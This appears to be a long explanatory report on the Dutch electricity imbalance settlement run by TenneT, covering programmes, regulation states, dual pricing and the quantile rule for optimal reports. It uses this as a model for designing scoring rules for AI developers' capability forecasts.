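# Asymmetric penalties for forecast errors: the Dutch electricity imbalance settlement as a model for scoring AI forecasts

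## What the Dutch settlement does and why it is compared with scoring forecasts

Under the Dutch electricity imbalance settlement, TenneT, the company that runs the national high-voltage grid, charges or pays firms for the gap between the electricity they planned to deliver or use and the amount that meters later recorded. It does this for every fifteen-minute block of the day. The price can depend on the direction of the gap, so a producer may lose more by delivering too little than by delivering too much. Firms have to allow for this when they plan, before they know how much they will actually deliver or use. Anyone who wanted to hold AI developers to forecasts of how capable or dangerous their next systems will be would have to decide whether to penalize overestimates and underestimates differently. The Dutch market has more than twenty years of experience with such penalties, applied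 with real money.

### Why a grid needs programmes

An electricity grid stores almost no energy, so generators must supply exactly as much power as users take out (plus some losses) at every moment. When users draw more than generators supply, the spinning machines in power stations slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its standard value, 50 hertz in Europe. Too much supply pushes the frequency up. Small drifts do no harm, but large ones can damage equipment and knock power stations off the grid, which makes a shortage worse. Under ACM's *Systeemcode elektriciteit 2026* (2026), the Dutch consumer and market regulator's grid code, automatic equipment starts cutting off customers at 49.0 hertz. It disconnects 7.5% of the load at that point and another 7.5% at each further drop of 0.2 hertz, reaching a total of 45% at 48.0 hertz.

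TenneT, the transmission system operator for electricity in the Netherlands, is responsible for keeping this balance from minute to minute. It does so by calling on reserves, firms that raise or lower their output or consumption on request. But Dutch lawmakers wanted the market to do most of the balancing beforehand. Brand and Kok (2003), in *Aanbodvoorspeller duurzame energie*, a report for the Dutch energy research centre ECN, remarked that the Netherlands differed at the time from many other places because market parties, rather than the grid operator, had to absorb the swings of wind power.

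Each connection to the grid belongs to the portfolio of a balance responsible party ("programme responsible party" in older documents), a firm that TenneT has accredited and that pays for deviations. Suppliers arrange this for households. A large factory or wind farm can take on the role itself or hand it to a specialist. To be accredited, a firm must provide a bank guarantee that increases with its trading volume and with the capacity of the larger connections it is responsible for.

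Every day before 14:30, the party files its programme for the following day. TenneT's *Our key tasks* describes the programme as the sum of the party's planned transactions. For each quarter-hour, the party lists what it has bought and sold, at home and across the border, and the net result is the energy it is due to put into the grid or take out. TenneT compares the parties' lists. If the buyer and seller report different amounts for a domestic trade, TenneT enters zero for both. A party that files nothing gets zeros for its domestic trades all day.

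ACM lets parties change an approved programme until 10:00 on the day after delivery, when they may already have a good idea of what they delivered. This rule would ruin a forecasting contest, but it does little harm in the Dutch settlement because a change to a domestic trade counts only if another party files the matching change. A wind farm that delivered 5 MWh less than its programme can correct the programme only by finding someone willing to sell it 5 MWh for a quarter-hour that is already over. That trade moves the error to the other firm's account and leaves the two firms' combined error unchanged.

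The measurements come from the grid operators, who send a first set by 16:00 on the day after delivery, a revised set on the fifth working day and a final one on the tenth. TenneT subtracts the programme from the metered amount, corrects for any energy it had called for, and settles the difference, which is the party's programme imbalance.

### One party's imbalance and the system's

Brand and Kok warn in a footnote against confusing the programme imbalance with the imbalance of the whole system, and the warning still holds. A programme imbalance is one firm's deviation, and the system imbalance is mostly what remains after all firms' deviations have partly cancelled out.

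Suppose a wind farm delivers 5 MWh more than its programme while all other parties together fall 25 MWh short. The farm's error reduces the system's shortage from 25 MWh to 20 MWh. If the others had instead delivered 25 MWh too much, the same error would have increased the surplus to 30 MWh. The two imbalances also differ in timing. TenneT's *Imbalance Pricing System* (2022) explains that a programme fixes an amount of energy for the whole quarter-hour, so a firm that is 2 MWh over in the first half and 2 MWh under in the second has no programme imbalance, although TenneT may have had to deal with both swings.

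Article 17 of the EU's electricity balancing regulation obliges each party to "strive to be balanced or help the power system to be balanced". A firm can therefore deviate from its programme and still meet this obligation if the deviation helps balance the system. The price of a deviation depends on the state of the system, under rules described in the next section, so the same error can cost the firm money in one quarter-hour and earn it money in the next.

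### One wind farm, one quarter-hour

A hypothetical 200 MW offshore wind farm delivers 50 MWh in a quarter-hour at full power. At noon on Monday, its owner has to settle on an output figure for Tuesday from 14:00 to 14:15. Wind power is hard to predict. In the practical tests that Brand and Kok reported, every 3 kWh of wind power came with 1 kWh of imbalance under a forecasting method that was advanced at the time, and with 1.3 kWh under a simpler one. Forecasts have improved since, but the owner still cannot know Tuesday's wind on Monday.

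What the owner has is a range of possibilities with odds attached. Say the weather model gives a 50% chance of an output between 10 and 20 MWh and a 50% chance of one between 20 and 50 MWh, with all values inside each range equally likely. This is a forecast distribution. The programme, however, has room for one number per quarter-hour, a point forecast, and there are several ways to boil the distribution down to one:

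- The median is 20 MWh, since the output is as likely to end up below that as above it.
- The mean, the average over all possibilities weighted by their probability, is 25 MWh. It is higher than the median because the upper range stretches further.
- A quantile is the value that the outcome falls below with a stated probability, called its level. At level 25% it is 15 MWh, at level 75% it is 35 MWh, and the median is simply the quantile at level 50%.

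All of these are true to the same belief. If the owner files 25 MWh and the farm delivers 31, it has a surplus of 6 MWh; if the farm delivers 18, it has a shortage of 7 MWh. (For a firm that uses electricity the words work the other way round: using less than the programme is a surplus.)

Without the grid, someone who simply wants the owner's forecast and pays for accuracy needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward or a penalty. The simplest one charges €1 for each MWh of error in either direction. With the distribution above, the expected penalty is €10.00 if the owner reports the median, 20, and about €10.42 if the owner reports 25. If the penalty is the square of the error instead, reporting 25 does better, with an expected penalty of about 142, compared with about 167 for reporting 20.

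A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects to do best under it by reporting what it believes. When the report is a single number, whether a rule is proper depends on which quantity was requested. In the example, the rule with the plain error is proper for the median, and the rule with the squared error is proper for the mean. An owner who has to report the mean but pays by the plain error saves money by writing 20 when the mean is 25. This is called shading, which means reporting something other than the quantity requested because doing so improves the expected score. Both rules penalize errors in the two directions equally, so a mismatch between the requested quantity and the rule is enough to cause shading, even without unequal penalties.

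Unequal penalties change the best report again. When a wind producer faces separate prices for surplus and shortage, its best offer is a particular quantile of its forecast distribution. *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* (2025) starts from this result, and a later section derives it.

### Belief and commitment

People in the industry often call the programme a forecast. Brand and Kok do, and TenneT writes that imbalances occur when production or consumption differs from what parties "forecast". This is harmless in daily use, but it blurs the distinction between two quite different things a reported number can be, and the comparison with AI depends on that distinction.

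An owner who gives a figure of 25 MWh may be stating a belief ("we expect to deliver 25 MWh") or making a commitment ("we will deliver 25 MWh"). If the owner expects 25 MWh but says it expects 20, it has misstated its belief. But it can sell only 20 MWh without lying, perhaps for good commercial reasons, and settle the rest later.

The programme has been a legal commitment from the start. Parliament added "programme responsibility" to the 1998 Electricity Act through an amending act, the *Wet van 3 juni 1999 tot wijziging van de Elektriciteitswet 1998* (Staatsblad, 1999). It required electricity users (other than the small, protected ones) and licence holders to draw up programmes for production, transport and consumption, and to act in accordance with them. Nothing in the definition concerns what a firm expects. The grid code published in the Staatscourant (2018) tied the newer European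 term, balancing responsibility, to the same duty. The Energy Act has since replaced the 1998 Act, with most of it in force from 1 January 2026 under a decree in the Staatsblad (2025). The bill for the Energy Act, published by Officiële bekendmakingen, defines a balance responsible party as whoever is responsible for the imbalance that it, or anyone it represents, causes. That wording puts more weight on answering for an imbalance than on avoiding one, but the programme still consists of trades, which are commitments.

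The current rules also separate forecasts from the commitments made in programmes, so in principle a Dutch wind farm can expect one amount, commit to another, and tell the authorities both. ACM provides for forecasts (*prognoses*) of the power that connections will feed in or take out, and TenneT must refuse a programme if these forecasts give it reason to expect problems transporting the power. Where grid operators manage congestion, a firm must report a change in its forecast immediately if the change exceeds 1 MW or 5% of its maximum capacity. The separation is not complete, because a grid operator managing congestion may also charge a firm for deviating from the data it supplied, including forecasts.

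*Every minute counts* (Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to control a 370 MW offshore wind farm in Belgium, lists three reasons why such a farm's output may depart from its trading schedule. The wind may differ from the forecast. The operator may turn the turbines down on purpose. Or the firm may have sold an amount that differed from its forecast, for instance to profit from a gap between market prices. The paper sets the last reason aside and assumes that the schedule equals the forecast. That is sensible in a study of turbine control, but this report can't assume the same because the difference between schedule and forecast is the problem it examines.

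A trace of that problem appears in advice that Brand and Kok gave in 2003. They told parties with wind power to keep their imbalance as small as possible and to avoid shortages, for which they might have to buy power at a high price. Avoiding surpluses mattered too, they wrote, but less. Those aims conflict, because a firm that worries more about shortages than about surpluses will want to file a lower number than its central estimate, and the more uncertain it is, the lower that number may be.

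A forecast of AI capabilities is supposed to state what the developer believes will happen. If a regulator asks a developer to forecast how many tasks in a test of hacking skill its next model will complete, the regulator wants to know what the developer expects so that it can prepare. It does not want the developer to train the model up or down until the result matches the forecast. A wind farm's programme is a commitment, so TenneT is usually glad when the farm trims its output to match it.

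### The question

If errors in one direction cost more, does a forecaster who maximises its payment still say what it believes? And would an AI developer?

The literature on wind power has long assumed that firms respond to such costs. *Wind Energy: Forecasting Challenges for Its Operational Management* (2013), a review, notes that uncertain production and unequal balancing prices together encourage producers to make more strategic offers. Such offers are not dishonest, because they are commitments, but this also limits what we can learn from the electricity market. Its records may show whether firms move their numbers when the costs are unequal. However, a firm that moves its programme has not misreported a belief, while a developer that did the same with a capability forecast might have. The developer may also gain or lose from the forecast itself, whatever the score, for example if a high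 number alarms regulators or attracts investors.

Suppose penalties on shortages lead the wind farm's owner to report 15 MWh when the median of its forecast is 20 MWh. Whether the owner has misreported depends on which quantity it was asked for. If it was asked for the median, the report is 5 MWh too low and will mislead a reader who takes it at face value. If it was asked for the amount that output has only a 25% chance of falling below, 15 MWh is the exact and honest answer, and anyone who knows that the 25% level was requested can read it correctly. TenneT doesn't have to specify a quantity, because it needs a programme to settle against and can leave each firm to work out which number is cheapest to report. A regulator that wants to learn from a developer's forecast has to name the quantity before it sets the penalties.

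## How the Dutch settlement prices an error in each quarter-hour

TenneT works out the price of an error afterwards, from the bids it accepted to balance the grid during that quarter-hour. When the wind farm's owner files 25 MWh on Monday, it does not know what a missing megawatt-hour on Tuesday afternoon will cost, or even whether it will cost anything.

### From bids to a price in each direction

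The firms that act as TenneT's reserves send it bids for each quarter-hour, each with a quantity and a price per MWh. In an upward bid, a firm offers to put more electricity into the grid or take less out, and in a downward bid it offers the reverse. Under TenneT's *Implementing rules with regard to the Electricity Network Code* (2022), any party with a connection larger than 60 MW must offer all the extra power it could supply, and smaller parties may choose to bid.

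For a downward bid, the firm usually pays TenneT. A gas plant that reduces its output saves fuel and keeps the income from electricity it has already sold, so it can afford to pay. If it bids €40, it pays TenneT €40 for each MWh it cuts. A wind farm saves no fuel and may lose a subsidy, so it may bid a negative price, in which case TenneT pays the farm.

TenneT accepts upward bids from the cheapest up and downward bids from the highest price down. Suppose it holds these bids for Tuesday from 14:00 to 14:15, each for 50 MW:

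- upward at €70, €90, €120 and €180 per MWh;
- downward at €40, €25, €10 and −€15 per MWh.

If the grid needs 130 MW more, TenneT accepts the first three upward bids, and all three firms receive the highest price accepted, €120, which is the marginal price for upward regulation. If the grid has 80 MW too much, TenneT accepts the first two downward bids, and both firms pay the lowest price accepted, €25. TenneT also has a slower incident reserve under contract for large disturbances, which sets the price if its price is more extreme than that of the bids.

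Netbeheer Nederland's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel biedprijsladder* (2026), a proposal by the association of Dutch grid operators, argues that paying everyone the marginal price lets firms bid their true costs, because a low bid does not reduce what they receive. TenneT points out that the imbalance price also restrains bidders. If TenneT accepts a firm's extreme bid, the firm may have to pay that same price on its own shortage.

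The mid-price is the average of the lowest upward bid and the highest downward bid, here (€70 + €40) / 2 = €55. TenneT uses this price for quarter-hours in which it accepts no bids.

### Four states, and usually one price

TenneT writes that "in the Netherlands, we have two imbalance prices", one for surplus and one for shortage. The two prices are equal in three of the four regulation states.

| Regulation state | What TenneT called for | Price for a shortage | Price for a surplus |
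|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Mid-price | Mid-price |
| +1 | More power | Upward price | Upward price |
| −1 | Less power | Downward price | Downward price |
| 2 | Both, without a steady trend | Upward price, or the mid-price if that is higher | Downward price, or the mid-price if that is lower |

When the price is positive, a party with a shortage pays it to TenneT and a party with a surplus receives it. When the price is negative, the payments reverse, so the party with the surplus pays TenneT to take its electricity.

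TenneT tracks the balance delta, which is the upward power it is calling for minus the downward power. State 2 applies when TenneT regulates in both directions and the balance delta both rises and falls within the quarter-hour, so that no single direction is clearly the helpful one. If the balance delta instead climbs steadily from −80 MW to +130 MW over the quarter-hour, TenneT has called for both less and more power, but the state is +1 because the balance delta never fell. Likewise, a steady decline gives state −1.

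In state 2, the mid-price replaces both imbalance prices when bids cross, so the price for a shortage can never be lower than the price for a surplus. If the cheapest upward bid is €40, the highest downward bid is €50, and TenneT accepts only those two, then without this rule a firm with a shortage would pay €40 and a firm with a surplus would receive €50. With electricity selling at €45 on the ordinary market, a firm could make money by being wrong in either direction.

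### What an error costs compared with a perfect forecast

The cost of an error depends on both the imbalance price and the price at which the farm already sold the electricity in its programme. Most trade for the next day goes through the day-ahead market. If the price there was €60 per MWh, the owner earned 25 × €60 = €1,500 on its programme of 25 MWh.

In a quarter-hour in state +1, TenneT calls for 130 MW more, and the single imbalance price is €120 per MWh. The farm has sold 25 MWh at €60 each, for €1,500. If it delivers 18 MWh, it pays €840 for the 7 MWh shortage and keeps €660. With a perfect forecast it would have sold 18 MWh for €1,080, so the error cost €420. If it delivers 31 MWh, it receives €720 for the 6 surplus MWh, for a total of €2,220. A perfect forecast would have brought in only €1,860, so the error earned the owner €360.

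**A quarter-hour in state 2.** TenneT first calls for 130 MW more, then for 80 MW less when the wind picks up across the country. The shortage price is €120 and the surplus price is €25. A delivery of 18 MWh costs the owner €420, as before. But the 6 MWh of surplus now bring in only €25 each, or €150 in all. With a perfect forecast, the owner would have sold them on Monday for €360, so the error costs €210.

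In general, the unit cost of a shortage is the shortage price minus the day-ahead price, and the unit cost of a surplus is the day-ahead price minus the surplus price. The example gives:

| State | Unit cost of a shortage | Unit cost of a surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (price €55) | −€5 | €5 |
| +1 (price €120) | €60 | −€60 |
| −1 (price €25) | −€35 | €35 |
| 2 (prices €120 and €25) | €60 | €35 |

Whenever there is one imbalance price, the unit costs of a shortage and a surplus are the same amount with opposite signs. Both can cost money at once only in state 2. There, the two unit costs add up to the gap between the two imbalance prices, €95, and the day-ahead price affects only how that total is split. At a day-ahead price of €60, a shortage is the worse error, but at €90 the unit costs would be €30 for a shortage and €65 for a surplus, making a surplus the worse error.

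Asymmetry has two sources. One is the pair of prices in state 2. The other applies in every state and doesn't require a second price. If imbalance prices are above the day-ahead price on average, shortages cost money on average and surpluses earn it. Suppose the prices in the table recur, with 45% of quarter-hours in state +1, 45% in state −1 and 10% in state 2, and the farm's errors are unrelated to the state. The average unit cost is then €17.25 for a shortage and −€7.75 for a surplus. These add up to €9.50, which is 10% of the €95 gap between the two prices in state 2. This sum is the part of the cost that a firm can't avoid by choosing which way to err, and it depends only on how often state 2 occurs and how far apart the two prices are when it does.

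The assumption about the farm's errors is too favourable to wind farms. According to Netbeheer Nederland's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel schaarstebeprijzing onbalans en balanceringsenergie* (2026), mistaken short-term forecasts, mainly of the weather, have been the primary cause of large shortages in the Dutch market. An unexpected drop in wind tends to affect many farms at once, so TenneT has to call for more power just when those farms are short. A wind farm will therefore face the high price more often when it is short than when it has a surplus. Its errors can still earn money, but less often than those of a firm whose errors are unrelated to the weather.

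TenneT has no financial interest in the settlement, because it carries any surplus or shortfall over into the next year's grid tariffs.

### From 2001 to the end of the incentive component

The settlement has kept its main features for a quarter of a century. TenneT (2022), in its biennial report on balancing, dates the fifteen-minute period and the national settlement principles to 2001, and dual pricing started in the same year. The rules for when state 2 applies have changed since. *Transparantie voor onbalanssystematiek* (Godfried, Hakvoort and colleagues, 2004) examined the system for TenneT and DTe, then the energy regulator. A year later TenneT overhauled its pricing document and redefined two-sided regulation, the situation that leads to state 2. TenneT has used the mid-price for crossed bids since 2015.

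For almost twenty years the imbalance price could also include an incentive component, a surcharge meant to discourage deviations more strongly than the bid prices alone did. It appeared in the first drafts of the pricing rules in 2000, and TenneT abolished it in July 2020. Since then the bids and the contracted reserve have determined the imbalance price, with no separate penalty. This makes the Dutch tariff an unusual model for a scoring rule, because its unit costs of error come from the cost of keeping the grid in balance and were not chosen to obtain good forecasts.

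### The 2021 request to keep two prices

In 2020 ACER, the EU agency in which national energy regulators work together, made single pricing the norm across Europe. A grid operator could keep dual pricing only in particular cases, such as periods when it had called for power in both directions, and only if it could show that a single price would make the grid harder to balance. In its *Aanvraag voor continuering van toepassing dual pricing* (2021), TenneT asked ACM to let it keep dual pricing. It conceded that no system was ideal but called the current one the least unfavourable choice, and it compared three ways to price the quarter-hours in state 2.

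The first was a single price, with the upward or downward price applying to everyone depending on whether the system had been short or long over the quarter-hour. This rewards firms that push in the direction that sets the price, but the direction the grid needs can change within the quarter-hour. Suppose TenneT calls for 120 MW more during the first ten minutes, or 20 MWh, and then a sudden surplus forces it to call for 60 MW less during the last five, or 5 MWh. The system was still short overall, so the high upward price applies throughout, and firms keep earning money by producing more while TenneT is trying to reduce the surplus. TenneT saw a second danger when the upward and downward amounts are nearly equal. The sign of the total then decides who gains, so firms with a surplus and firms with a shortage want it to tip in opposite directions. If both groups adjust their output to get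 the price they want, the grid swings between surplus and shortage.

The second option was to settle everything at the mid-price. This would give firms little reason to move in either direction, which is roughly what TenneT wants in state 2. But the mid-price does not rise when the imbalance grows, so if a power station failed during such a quarter-hour, firms would have no strong reason to correct the shortage. The mid-price also falls outside the limits EU law sets for the imbalance price.

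Dual pricing, the third option, makes a deviation in either direction unattractive, so firms have a reason to return to their programmes. TenneT acknowledged that this can also cause a new imbalance. Firms that deviated on purpose early in the quarter-hour to help the system may hurry back to their programmes once the direction changes, and many may do so at once. TenneT expected the effect to be limited because no firm gains by going past its own programme.

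Seven parties answered TenneT's consultation. Most agreed that dual pricing was imperfect but better than the alternatives, and some clearly preferred a single price. Some of the objections to dual pricing concerned fairness. A firm that supports the grid in the first minutes can end up paying for it when the state becomes 2, and this risk makes firms less willing to help. One respondent complained that calling for 1 MW in the last minute could trigger state 2, and proposed ignoring amounts below 20 MW. Another found it unreasonable that the upward price could be €300 while the downward price was −€100.

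Large firms have an advantage as well. Errors within one portfolio cancel out before TenneT charges for them, so a firm with wind, solar and industrial customers pays less for state 2 than a specialist with only solar panels. Some suppliers even profit by passing the imbalance prices on to their customers. If the prices are €120 and €25, and one customer is 5 MWh short while another is 5 MWh over, the supplier collects €600 from the first and pays €125 to the second. Its own imbalance is zero, so it owes TenneT nothing and keeps €475. In response to the complaints about solar and wind, TenneT said that it did not aim to shield firms from the risk of their own portfolios.

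The objection most relevant to the evidence was that the dangers TenneT warned about were speculative, things that "may and could happen". One respondent asked for a comparison with other countries, and another pointed to Belgium, which had recently introduced a single price. TenneT answered that the Belgian rules differed in too many other ways, such as how they paid for reserves, to isolate the effect of dual pricing. That is a fair point about Belgium, but TenneT's case still rests on reasoning about incentives, with no measurement of how much worse a single price would be.

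TenneT did promise to keep state 2 rare, aiming for less than 10% of all quarter-hours. Some respondents found that limit reasonable, while others found it too high and suggested 5–6% or no state 2 at all. TenneT can influence the share only a little, by making its automatic controller react more slowly, and it has to weigh that against how well the system stays balanced.

ACM approved the request in early 2022. Its decision that July, *Besluit van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt van 12 juli 2022* (2022), also made state 2 easier to predict. TenneT recalculates the balance delta every four seconds but publishes it only once a minute, so it had sometimes declared state 2 because of movements that firms could not see. Since the change, it has had to determine the state from the one-minute snapshots it publishes.

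### More quarter-hours with two prices

By 2025, the grid operators were worried that state 2 was becoming common. Netbeheer Nederland's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*, sent to ACM in March of that year, reports a growing number of quarter-hours in state 2, with the two prices further apart than usual. On some extreme days, the share of quarter-hours in state 2 reached 75%. With the €95 gap from the example, the average unit costs of shortage and surplus on such a day would add up to about €71, compared with €9.50 at the 10% share that TenneT aims for.

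The proposal blames installations that can change their output within moments and that react to the published balance delta. When TenneT reports a surplus, many of them switch off together, the surplus turns into a shortage, and they switch on again. Netbeheer Nederland shows one morning when the national imbalance swung with an amplitude of 1 GW between 8:00 and 10:00. Four large installations switched on and off during that time, too closely in step for the weather to be a likely cause. Netbeheer Nederland's measure of swings within the quarter-hour rose from about 40 MW in November and December 2023 to about 60 MW in July and August 2024. Part of that increase may be seasonal, because there is far more solar power in summer than in winter.

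These figures show a rise in state 2 and some very bad days, but not the average for 2025 or 2026, or whether TenneT has stayed below 10% over a whole year. In February 2026 the trade association Energy Storage NL still described state 2 as a regular occurrence, in comments that Netbeheer Nederland attached to its proposal on scarcity pricing. Anyone using the Dutch tariff as a model should therefore treat the share of state 2 as highly variable from day to day rather than assume 10%.

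As a first, temporary remedy, TenneT lengthened the delay in publishing the balance delta to five minutes on 3 December 2024. The grid operators then proposed that installations reacting to the published figures change their power by no more than 20% of maximum capacity per minute, or 100 MW per minute for installations above 500 MW. They rejected ending publication altogether because TenneT would normally have to buy more reserves without firms' responses.

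Spectral's *The Dutch Imbalance Market* (2025), a post by a company that sells control software to solar and wind farms, reports that TenneT later reversed the five-minute delay and began adjusting the controller that calls on reserves. The post also puts the increase in state 2 at 50%, but its description of its chart has state 2 occurring equally often under both delays, so the percentage deserves little weight. TenneT's *Balance delta* page now gives the delay only as "a few minutes". According to the page, the later overview of settlement prices takes precedence over the live figures, so a firm that watches the page can still only estimate the price it will pay.

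### PICASSO and scarcity pricing

The bids no longer come only from the Netherlands. Grid operators share automatic reserves through PICASSO, a European platform, so a surplus in one country can cover a shortage in another. TenneT had to replace its control system before it could connect, and ACM dealt with its request for more time in *Goedkeuring latere toetreding TenneT tot aFRR en mFRR platforms*. A change to the grid code in the Staatscourant (2024) added exchanges through the European platforms to the Dutch rules and let firms change their bids until 25 minutes before the quarter-hour instead of 30.

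Through PICASSO, a foreign bid can set the price of balancing energy in the Netherlands. The platform sets a new price every four seconds, but Dutch settlement still uses one marginal price per direction for the whole quarter-hour, a rule Netbeheer Nederland defends over a weighted average. A short spike can therefore still determine what a firm pays for fifteen minutes of error. Netbeheer Nederland says that participation has nonetheless flattened prices on average, and that firms with flexible installations have to earn their money in ever shorter periods. In 2021, TenneT said it could not predict how PICASSO would affect the frequency of state 2. Flatter prices would reduce the cost of an error and more frequent dual pricing would raise it, but the published figures do not show which effect is larger.

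The grid operators' 2026 proposal would also delay publication of the list of bids until the bids are final. TenneT has been publishing the list while firms could still change their own bids, so automated traders could use it to adjust their prices to those of competitors. Firms need the list to estimate how quickly the price will climb, and they would still see it before the quarter-hour starts.

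A larger change would add a scarcity component to the price when a shortage is so severe that TenneT runs out of reserves, because the highest bid then understates how scarce electricity is. The component would fit a straight line through the final 100 MW of bids and extend it beyond the last bid by the size of the uncovered shortage. If the line reached €500 per MWh at the last bid and rose by €5 for each additional MW, an uncovered shortage of 200 MW would give a price of €1,500 per MWh.

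The scarcity component was due to start on 1 December 2025, but ACM suspended it that November after firms said they could not prepare in time. In March 2026, Netbeheer Nederland proposed that TenneT calculate it from 14 January 2027 but not let it set prices until 14 January 2028, so that firms could watch it for a year without paying. It would apply only from the second quarter-hour of a scarcity, under the same ceiling as ordinary bids, currently €15,000 per MWh.

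The scarcity component would never apply in state 2. It would raise the single price for everyone, so a firm with a surplus would gain as much per MWh as a firm with a shortage would lose. All the scarcities that the grid operators have analysed so far were shortages of power, usually caused by bad weather forecasts. A wind farm would mostly face the new price on days when it and its neighbours had scheduled more power than they delivered.

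## Working out which report a tariff rewards

A firm that knows what an error costs in each direction can calculate the best number to file. Let u be the unit cost of a surplus and v the unit cost of a shortage, and assume for now that both are positive and that the firm knows them in advance. The hypothetical wind farm's unit costs here are those from the quarter-hour in state 2, when u was €35 and v was €60. The owner's forecast is still a 50% chance of an output between 10 and 20 MWh and a 50% chance of one between 20 and 50 MWh.

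### From two unit costs to a quantile

Suppose the owner plans a programme of 15 MWh. Output has a 75% chance of exceeding that, in which case each MWh added to the programme shrinks the surplus and saves €35. In the other 25% of cases, each added MWh enlarges the shortage and costs €60. The expected saving per added MWh is 0.75 × €35 = €26.25 and the expected cost is 0.25 × €60 = €15, so the owner should programme more than 15 MWh. At 20 MWh, output is equally likely to be above or below the programme. Each further MWh would save €17.50 on average and cost €30, so 20 MWh is too high.

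Somewhere in between, the two amounts are equal. Write F(q) for the probability that output falls below the programme q. Raising q slightly changes the expected cost, per MWh added, by

v × F(q) − u × (1 − F(q)).

F(q) never falls as q rises, so this expression starts out negative and turns positive only once. The expected cost is lowest at the point where it equals zero, which is where

F(q) = u / (u + v).

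The best programme is therefore the quantile at level u/(u + v). In the example, that level is 35/95, or about 37%, and the quantile is 17.4 MWh. Filing 17.4 MWh has an expected cost of about €396, compared with €412.50 for the median, 20 MWh, and about €495 for the mean, 25 MWh.

The mean does badly because the condition depends only on how often output falls on each side of the programme, not on how far away it falls. If the upper half of the forecast ran from 20 to 40 MWh instead of from 20 to 50, the mean would drop from 25 to 22.5 MWh, but the best programme would still be 17.4 MWh. The level is 50% only when u and v are equal, and then the best report is the median.

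Economists call this the newsvendor problem. A vendor buys newspapers in the morning for €1 each and sells them for €3, without knowing how many customers will come. Each unsold copy loses €1, and each customer who leaves without a paper costs the vendor €2 in lost profit, so the vendor should order the 2/3 quantile of demand. *Wind Energy* traces the problem to 1961 work by Raiffa and Schlaifer and credits Bremnes with first solving it for wind power, in 2004.

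### The Dutch averages for 2002

*On the Quality and Value of Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Generation* (Pinson, Juban and Kariniotakis, 2006) applied the rule to a simulated Danish wind farm selling its power on the Dutch market throughout 2002. On average, a surplus cost €10.93 per MWh and a shortage cost €4.03. The level is therefore 10.93/14.96, or 73%, so a farm facing those average costs should have reported an output that it had a 27% chance of exceeding.

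Take a farm whose output over an hour is equally likely to be anywhere from 3 to 9 MW. Its mean and median are both 6 MW, and the quantile at level 73% is 7.38 MW. Moving the report from 6 to 7.38 has these effects:

| Report | Expected cost | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 MW | €11.22 | 1.50 MW |
| 7.38 MW | €8.83 | 1.82 MW |

The expected cost falls by about 21%, and the expected absolute error rises by the same percentage. The percentages match because every value in the range is equally likely; with other distributions they generally differ. The farm earns more by submitting a less accurate forecast, and anyone who reads 7.38 MW as its central estimate will expect 1.38 MW too much.

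The yearly average hides large changes from quarter to quarter. The last column applies each quarter's averages to the same 3-to-9 MW forecast.

| Quarter of 2002 | Unit cost of a shortage | Unit cost of a surplus | Level | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.33 | €16.22 | 98% | 8.88 MW |
| 2 | €1.34 | €11.13 | 89% | 8.36 MW |
| 3 | €8.22 | €8.51 | 51% | 6.05 MW |
| 4 | €6.97 | €7.61 | 52% | 6.13 MW |

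An owner who followed the rule would have cut the farm's report by almost a third between the first and third quarters, even with the same forecast of the wind. In the simulation, Pinson and colleagues assumed that the owner could predict these quarterly averages perfectly. A real owner could not, and a wrong estimate could be expensive. For example, using the annual level of 73% in the third quarter would have made the farm's expected cost about 20% higher than reporting the median.

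In 2002, surpluses were on average a much more expensive error than shortages. This fits poorly with Brand and Kok's 2003 advice that wind producers should worry more about shortages. An owner who fears a rare but ruinous shortage may still want to file a low number to reduce that risk, but the averages do not support doing so.

### The same rule in prices

Each unit cost is the gap between the day-ahead price and one of the two imbalance prices, so the rule can also be written as

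level = (day-ahead price − surplus price) / (shortage price − surplus price).

The level measures where the day-ahead price lies between the two imbalance prices. If the day-ahead price is close to the surplus price, a surplus costs little, so the best report is low. If it is close to the shortage price, a shortage costs little, so the best report is high.

The owner doesn't know the imbalance prices when filing, so it has to use estimates in the formula. An earlier paper on the Dutch market, *Trading Wind Generation From Short-Term Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power*, left some doubt about which estimates to use. Dent, Bialek and Hobbs, in *Opportunity Cost Bidding by Wind Generators in Forward Markets*, showed that they should be the expected imbalance prices, given the day-ahead price. In Great Britain in 2008, the expected shortage price was about 1.2 times the price on the forward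 market, where firms trade ahead of delivery, and the expected surplus price was about 0.7 times the forward price. This gives a level of 0.3/0.5, or 60%. In 2004 the shortage price was about 1.4 times the forward price, which gives a level of 0.3/0.7, or 43%. The owner of a British wind farm should therefore have filed less than the median in 2004 and more than the median in 2008.

Averaging the prices and then taking the ratio can give a very different answer from averaging the ratios. *Distributionally Robust Trading Strategies for Renewable Energy Producers* (Pinson, 2022) analyses a form of dual pricing common in the Nordic countries. A firm whose error helps the system gets the day-ahead price, so only one direction of error costs anything in a given period. Pinson divides each period's loss by the size of the penalty, so the level becomes the probability that a surplus is the costly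 direction.

Suppose that a surplus costs €10 in half of all periods and a shortage costs €40 in the other half. Pinson's definition gives a level of 50%. The expected cost is €5 for a surplus (u) and €20 for a shortage (v), which gives a level of 20%, the right one for a firm that wants to maximise its earnings. The two levels agree only if penalties are equally large on average in both directions. The same paper's practical advice is safer, because it bases the estimate of the level on average penalties as well as on how often each direction is the costly one.

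A firm usually offers its power before it knows the day-ahead price. Suppose it expects a surplus price of €40 and a shortage price of €120 whatever the day-ahead price turns out to be. At a day-ahead price of €60 the level is 25%, and at €100 it is 75%, so the firm should submit a curve that offers more power at higher prices. If the expected shortage penalty grows faster than the surplus penalty as the day-ahead price rises, the firm wants to sell less at higher prices. Dent and colleagues point out that some markets forbid such offers to prevent abuse of market power.

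### One price for both directions

With a single imbalance price, the shortage price and the surplus price are equal, and the formula above divides by zero. Write D for the day-ahead price, P for the imbalance price and W for the output. The farm's revenue is

D × q + P × (W − q) = (D − P) × q + P × W.

The owner controls only q. Each MWh added to the programme changes the expected revenue by D minus the expected value of P, whether q is 5 or 45 MWh, so the owner has no reason to stop partway. *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the farm should offer its full capacity if it expects the day-ahead price to be higher than the imbalance price, and nothing otherwise.

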